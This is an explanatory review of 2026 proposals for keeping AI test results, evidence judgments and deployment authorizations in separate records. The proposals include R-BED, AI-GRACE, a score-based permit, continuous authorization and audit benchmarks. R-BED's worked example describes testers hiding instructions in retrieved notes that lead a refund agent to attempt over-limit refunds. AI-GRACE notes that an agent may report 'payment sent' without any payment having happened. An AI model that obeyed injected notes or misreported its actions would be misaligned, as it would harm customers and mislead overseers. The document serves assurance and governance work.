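People can easily mistake a completed audit for a finding that a model is safe. To prevent such mistakes, several researchers proposed in 2026 that organizations record their test results, their judgment of the evidence and their decision in separate places, so that nobody could present one as another. Most of these designs have not been implemented.

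### R-BED's three records

The most detailed design, Risk-Based Evaluability Design (*R-BED*, Srivastava 2026), specifies three records. The test result contains counts, confidence intervals and traces of what the system did. The evidence assessment gives each claim about the system a status, with reasons. The deployment decision records what the organization will do and who authorized it. A good test result does not automatically change a claim's status, and deployment still needs separate authorization when the status is good.

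| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Supported (bounded) | Adequate evidence supports the claim, but only for the tested versions, population, period and conditions |
| Refuted | Sound evidence shows a violation of something the claim requires |
| Unresolved | The evidence is missing, weak or too uncertain |
| Not applicable | Someone has documented why the claim does not apply |

For a claim about a rate, the team has to set the highest acceptable rate before the test. The claim counts as supported only if the upper confidence bound is at or below that limit, and an unresolved claim never counts as safe.

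The assessment also grades the independence of whoever produced the evidence. At I0, the team that built or runs the system tests it. At I1, the tester is a separate team in the same reporting line; at I2, an independent function with its own reporting line; and at I3, an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. An audit firm that hopes to keep its client might not qualify for I3. Srivastava notes that independence doesn't make evidence correct.

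The organization then chooses to deploy the system, restrict it, escalate the decision, fix a problem or stop. Eight rules limit the choice. For example, every authorization needs a named person and an expiry date, and nobody may deploy a system while a material claim is refuted. Where the possible harm is severe or irreversible, the approver can't be the owner of the evaluation or the business. The organization can make an exception to a rule, but it has to record who approved it and why, and the exception doesn't change the claim's status. If an official released a model against the evidence, the record would still show the claim as unresolved.

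### A refund agent in all three records

Srivastava's worked example is an invented customer-support agent that answers questions and pays refunds up to a limit. Testers hide instructions in notes that the agent retrieves, and 3 of 20 notes lead it to attempt a refund above the limit. This refutes the claim that a note can't override the refund policy, because that claim allows no violations.

A check on the company's server is supposed to reject such refunds whatever the model requests. The team forces 25 attempts, and none succeeds. As with the 300 attacks in the section on cryptographic proof, the true success rate could still be above zero. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 13.7%, above the 10% limit the team had set. The team then adds an independent authorization service, and a reviewer from outside the build team forces 60 attempts. Again none succeeds, and the upper end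 of the interval falls to 6.0%.

| Record | First test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | 0 of 25 over-limit refunds completed | 0 of 60 over-limit refunds completed |
| Evidence assessment | Unresolved, because the bound of 13.7% exceeds the limit | Supported for this version, because the bound of 6.0% is within the limit |
| Deployment decision | Restrict the agent to a sandbox | Restrict it to 5% of tickets for 30 days |

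If the company had kept only one record with the entry "passed", both columns would look the same.

The retest still doesn't justify full deployment. The notes can still mislead the model, and the company has no evidence yet from realistic use that the model complies with its absolute ban on unauthorized refunds. The company probably can never fully prove compliance, since no number of correct refunds rules out a future unauthorized one.

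The 10% limit is also loose, and Srivastava defends it only for a small pilot with human approval. At the rate in the first test, about 15 of every 100 tickets containing malicious notes would lead to an over-limit refund attempt. The 6.0% bound allows for roughly one of those 15 attempts to succeed.

R-BED also gives evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. In the example, a small edit to the prompt has no effect, but a major change to the model invalidates the over-limit test, so the claim becomes unresolved again and someone has to review the authorization. This addresses the problem of outdated evidence, which Assurance 2.0 illustrates with a test oracle. R-BED does not yet handle many small edits that add up to a large change.

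By the test in the first section, R-BED separates relevance, reliance, review and authorization. Weak evidence can block deployment, but deployment still needs authorization when the evidence is strong. R-BED does less for authenticity because, although it keeps traces and version numbers, none of its eight rules requires a team to report every run. Srivastava also concedes that a system can satisfy all the rules and still be unsafe if the tests were poor.

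### Legal permission in AI-GRACE

R-BED leaves legal analysis to other specialists. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) includes it in one of three conditions for deploying an AI agent. The organization must demonstrate that its technology can support the agent safely. It must have permission under the law, its contracts and its own policies. Someone accountable must also accept the remaining risk. According to the paper, "none of these conditions establishes the others."

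Cuneo and colleagues give the example of a fictional bank that wants an assistant to explain bills and arrange payments. The bank's existing payment service is good enough for its current purpose, but nobody has shown that it works safely with the assistant. They therefore record the service as "sufficient" and the connection to the assistant as "not yet demonstrated". The bank authorizes only engineering and testing. If it later approves the assistant, customers will have to approve each payment.

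AI-GRACE also distinguishes an agent's account of an action from the record of what happened. If the assistant writes "payment sent", the bank must match that message to its own payment records before counting the task as complete. The message may be an authentic record of what the assistant wrote but poor evidence that any money moved.

### A permit computed from scores

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a single answer to whether an AI system may be deployed, which a regulator, insurer or hospital can look up. The operator submits a bundle of documents and test reports, each with a hash. Software checks that every required type of evidence is present. The system then gets scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, externality (its effects on third parties), control and auditability. By default, it receives a permit if its lowest score meets the threshold for its use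 and jurisdiction.

Suppose a hospital tool needs 80 on each measure and scores 84, 88, 81, 90 and 85. Every score meets the threshold, but in safety-critical settings the lower end of each confidence interval must meet it too. If the interval around 81 runs from 76 to 86, the software denies the tool a permit. An approved system gets a signed certificate with an expiry date, which an authority can revoke.

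Software can compute a decision from evidence without conflating the two. A regulator can decide in advance which scores are good enough, and the software then applies that decision to each system. Because the rule is public and the permit can be revoked, a good enough score creates a presumption in favor of permission. Applying a fixed rule also has an advantage over human discretion, because an official under pressure from a minister couldn't simply approve a system whose score was too low.

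The problem starts at an earlier step, because Saparning does not specify how evidence becomes a score, such as how a report on discrimination becomes an 81. It also defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm. Read literally, this means a more dangerous system would score higher and be more likely to get a permit. Saparning evidently means the reverse, but software would apply the formula as written.

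Saparning also overstates what hashes can detect, arguing that a mismatch would expose a fake audit. If an auditor invented the report before anyone hashed it, the hash will match. The check for required evidence is meant to prevent selective disclosure, but disclosing only one good report out of five would satisfy it.

Under the permit, an unaltered file counts as authentic and a complete set of documents counts as adequate evidence. The permit therefore reintroduces conflation because of how it treats evidence, not because software makes the final calculation. Anyone who relied on the certificate would make the same mistake.

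### Permission that shrinks when evidence stops applying

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, also has software compute permission, but never above a ceiling that a person has set. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*),

where *X* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence can remain valid while conditions move outside those it covers. This distinction resembles the one between authenticity and relevance, except that the software keeps checking both.

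Shajari built a prototype for a trading agent. The agent's owner sets a ceiling of $30,000 per order, and the current policy and evidence allow $10,000. When the market enters conditions that the evaluations didn't cover, the software cuts the limit to $1,000 and withdraws permission to trade with real money. The agent may then only propose simulated orders for a person to approve. The software restores the permission once the market returns to familiar conditions, though the agent has not changed at any point.

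Shajari also applied two policies to the same evidence. After the market changed, the cautious policy allowed $1,000 and no real trading, while the more tolerant one allowed $5,000 and real trading. The evidence did not determine how much risk the owner should accept.

Each change in permission gets a new number. If an order approved under the old limit is still waiting in a queue, a gateway rejects it before it reaches the broker.

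The prototype's 48 scenario tests cover one field and use a simulated broker. They show that the software can follow its rules, but not that $1,000 is a sensible limit. The method also depends on detecting changes in conditions and on having already listed the evidence those changes affect. Cutting permission unnecessarily means missing some trades, but restoring it too early could lose a lot of money, so an owner might reasonably require a person to confirm any restoration.

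Some proposals for internet standards make similar distinctions. In *EP Authorization Receipts*, Schrock (2026) describes a signed record that a person confirmed an action, and states that "A receipt is evidence, not authorization." Another draft by Schrock separates observing an agent's performance, qualifying it under a policy and authorizing a particular action. Both are individual drafts, not adopted standards.

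### What researchers have tested

R-BED, AI-GRACE and Saparning's permit are only proposals. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses, including whether reviewers would agree on a claim's status, and has tested none of them. The calculations for the refund agent are reproducible, but the test counts are invented.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, applied a related design to the structural analysis of a wing-spar segment. Tan divided the work into 17 units and fixed the criteria in advance. A design program written by AI passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses also looked good, but there was too little evidence that they would stay the same on a finer computational grid. Under Tan's procedure, the stresses therefore did not count as a pass and were left to an engineer's judgment. This is how separate records should work, but it is only one case, and Tan, who devised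 the method, does not claim that it establishes structural safety.

*DEMM-Bench* tests what happens when someone checks only that a record exists. It contains 64 artificial cases about decisions by AI agents. Eight have complete records, and the other 56 have records with missing or contradictory information, such as who authorized an action or which policy applied.

| Check | Cases wrongly accepted | Share of all 64 cases |
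|---|---|---|
| A trace of the agent's actions exists | 48 | 75% |
| A correctly formatted record exists | 48 | 75% |
| A ledger entry exists | 32 | 50% |
| Four kinds of document all exist | 0 | 0% |
| The main record passes the validity rules for its type | 0 | 0% |

These percentages depend on how the author built the cases. Seven-eighths of the cases were defective, so accepting every case would have been wrong 87.5% of the time. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how often real records have such gaps.

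The results also give limited support for elaborate records. A simple checklist of four documents identified the defective cases just as well as the author's scorer did, which examines eight properties of each decision. The scorer can also indicate what is missing, but it classified only 56% of the properties correctly.

In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) compared existing frameworks for auditing AI. Their search returned 20,973 records. They removed duplicates, read 124 papers in full and kept thirteen frameworks, which they scored from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit.

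NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide separate from the agencies' security procedure, scored relatively well on governance. It scored 0 for audit because it does not specify how to turn measurements into a finding. Some technical designs scored well on operations because they collect structured logs, but they generally scored 0 for governance because they don't define an acceptable result. None of the thirteen reached level 4 on all three scales, the point at which Lupo and colleagues consider a framework ready for continuous assurance.

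The scales give higher scores mostly for automation and continuous monitoring, so a framework can score low without confusing the five questions. Lupo and colleagues designed the scales and rated their own framework at level 4. Their framework reduces evidence to success or failure, which discards information that R-BED keeps. It would have to record the refund agent's 0 of 25 as a success or a failure, although the evidence is unresolved.

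### Who must justify reliance in public services

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) combines an experiment with a study of official documents. The experiment used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics. Eight reasonable set-ups had nearly the same accuracy when compared with human coding, from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yet 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the set-up. For example, five set-ups filed an MP's question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, while three filed it under social welfare.

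Agreement between set-ups did not guarantee a correct label either. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same answer, but the human coders gave a different one. Yorke also showed how selective reporting can make a system look better. Excluding every question on which the set-ups disagreed raised the default set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any answers.

Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that sends low-confidence answers to a human. It flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the set-up. If a record contains only the statement "humans review uncertain answers", a reader therefore can't tell whether humans review almost none of the answers or a large share of them. Part of the difference may come from how the software measured confidence, since in some set-ups it may have read the score before the model reached its final answer.

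Yorke examined 37 UK and EU documents to find who has to justify relying on such results. Under the UK documents, public bodies are mostly expected to check their own use of AI, while the EU documents assign much of the testing to providers. A public body that builds a classifier on a purchased model can itself be the provider under the AI Act, so it may have both duties. Both sets leave important choices of measures and passing scores to the organizations and don't consistently require reports on changing answers or excluded cases.

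Yorke suggests a short record of the intended use, the tested version, any exclusions, the results, the rule for human review and the person responsible for the assessment. It would also list what hasn't been tested. The experiment covers one model and one task, the documents don't show what public bodies do in practice, and nobody has tested the suggested record.

### Paperwork and responsibility

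Even the invented refund agent needs four claims, four pieces of dated evidence, a monitoring plan and an authorization. An organization with hundreds of agents might produce thousands of entries and read few of them. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody knows how large the burden would be, and Cuneo and colleagues concede that maintaining the records costs money. US agencies have had trouble completing a much shorter set of fields for their high-impact AI.

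Responsibility can also become divided. If the refund agent overpays, the tester can say the counts were right, the assessor can say the claim was only "bounded", and the approver can say the assessor had supported it. In the fictional bank, at least six owners each hold part of the record.

Saparning argues that responsibility is already spread among vendors, deployers and regulators, and that a permit would create one point of control. But a computed permit could also give everyone an excuse. The operator could cite the certificate and the regulator could cite the score, when perhaps nobody had judged that particular system.

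A better remedy is to make one person answerable for the decision, as a federal agency does with its authorizing official. R-BED also requires a named authorizer. Separate records then help investigators find out whether the test was wrong, the assessor misread it or the authorizer knowingly accepted the risk. They can also help outsiders. NASA's inventory had a separate entry for independent review, so reporters could see that the agency had not completed one.

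The records can also be much shorter than R-BED's when less is at stake. For the refund agent, three lines would preserve the main distinctions: none of 60 forced attempts succeeded; the true rate for this version is probably no higher than 6.0%; and a named manager has approved a 30-day pilot.
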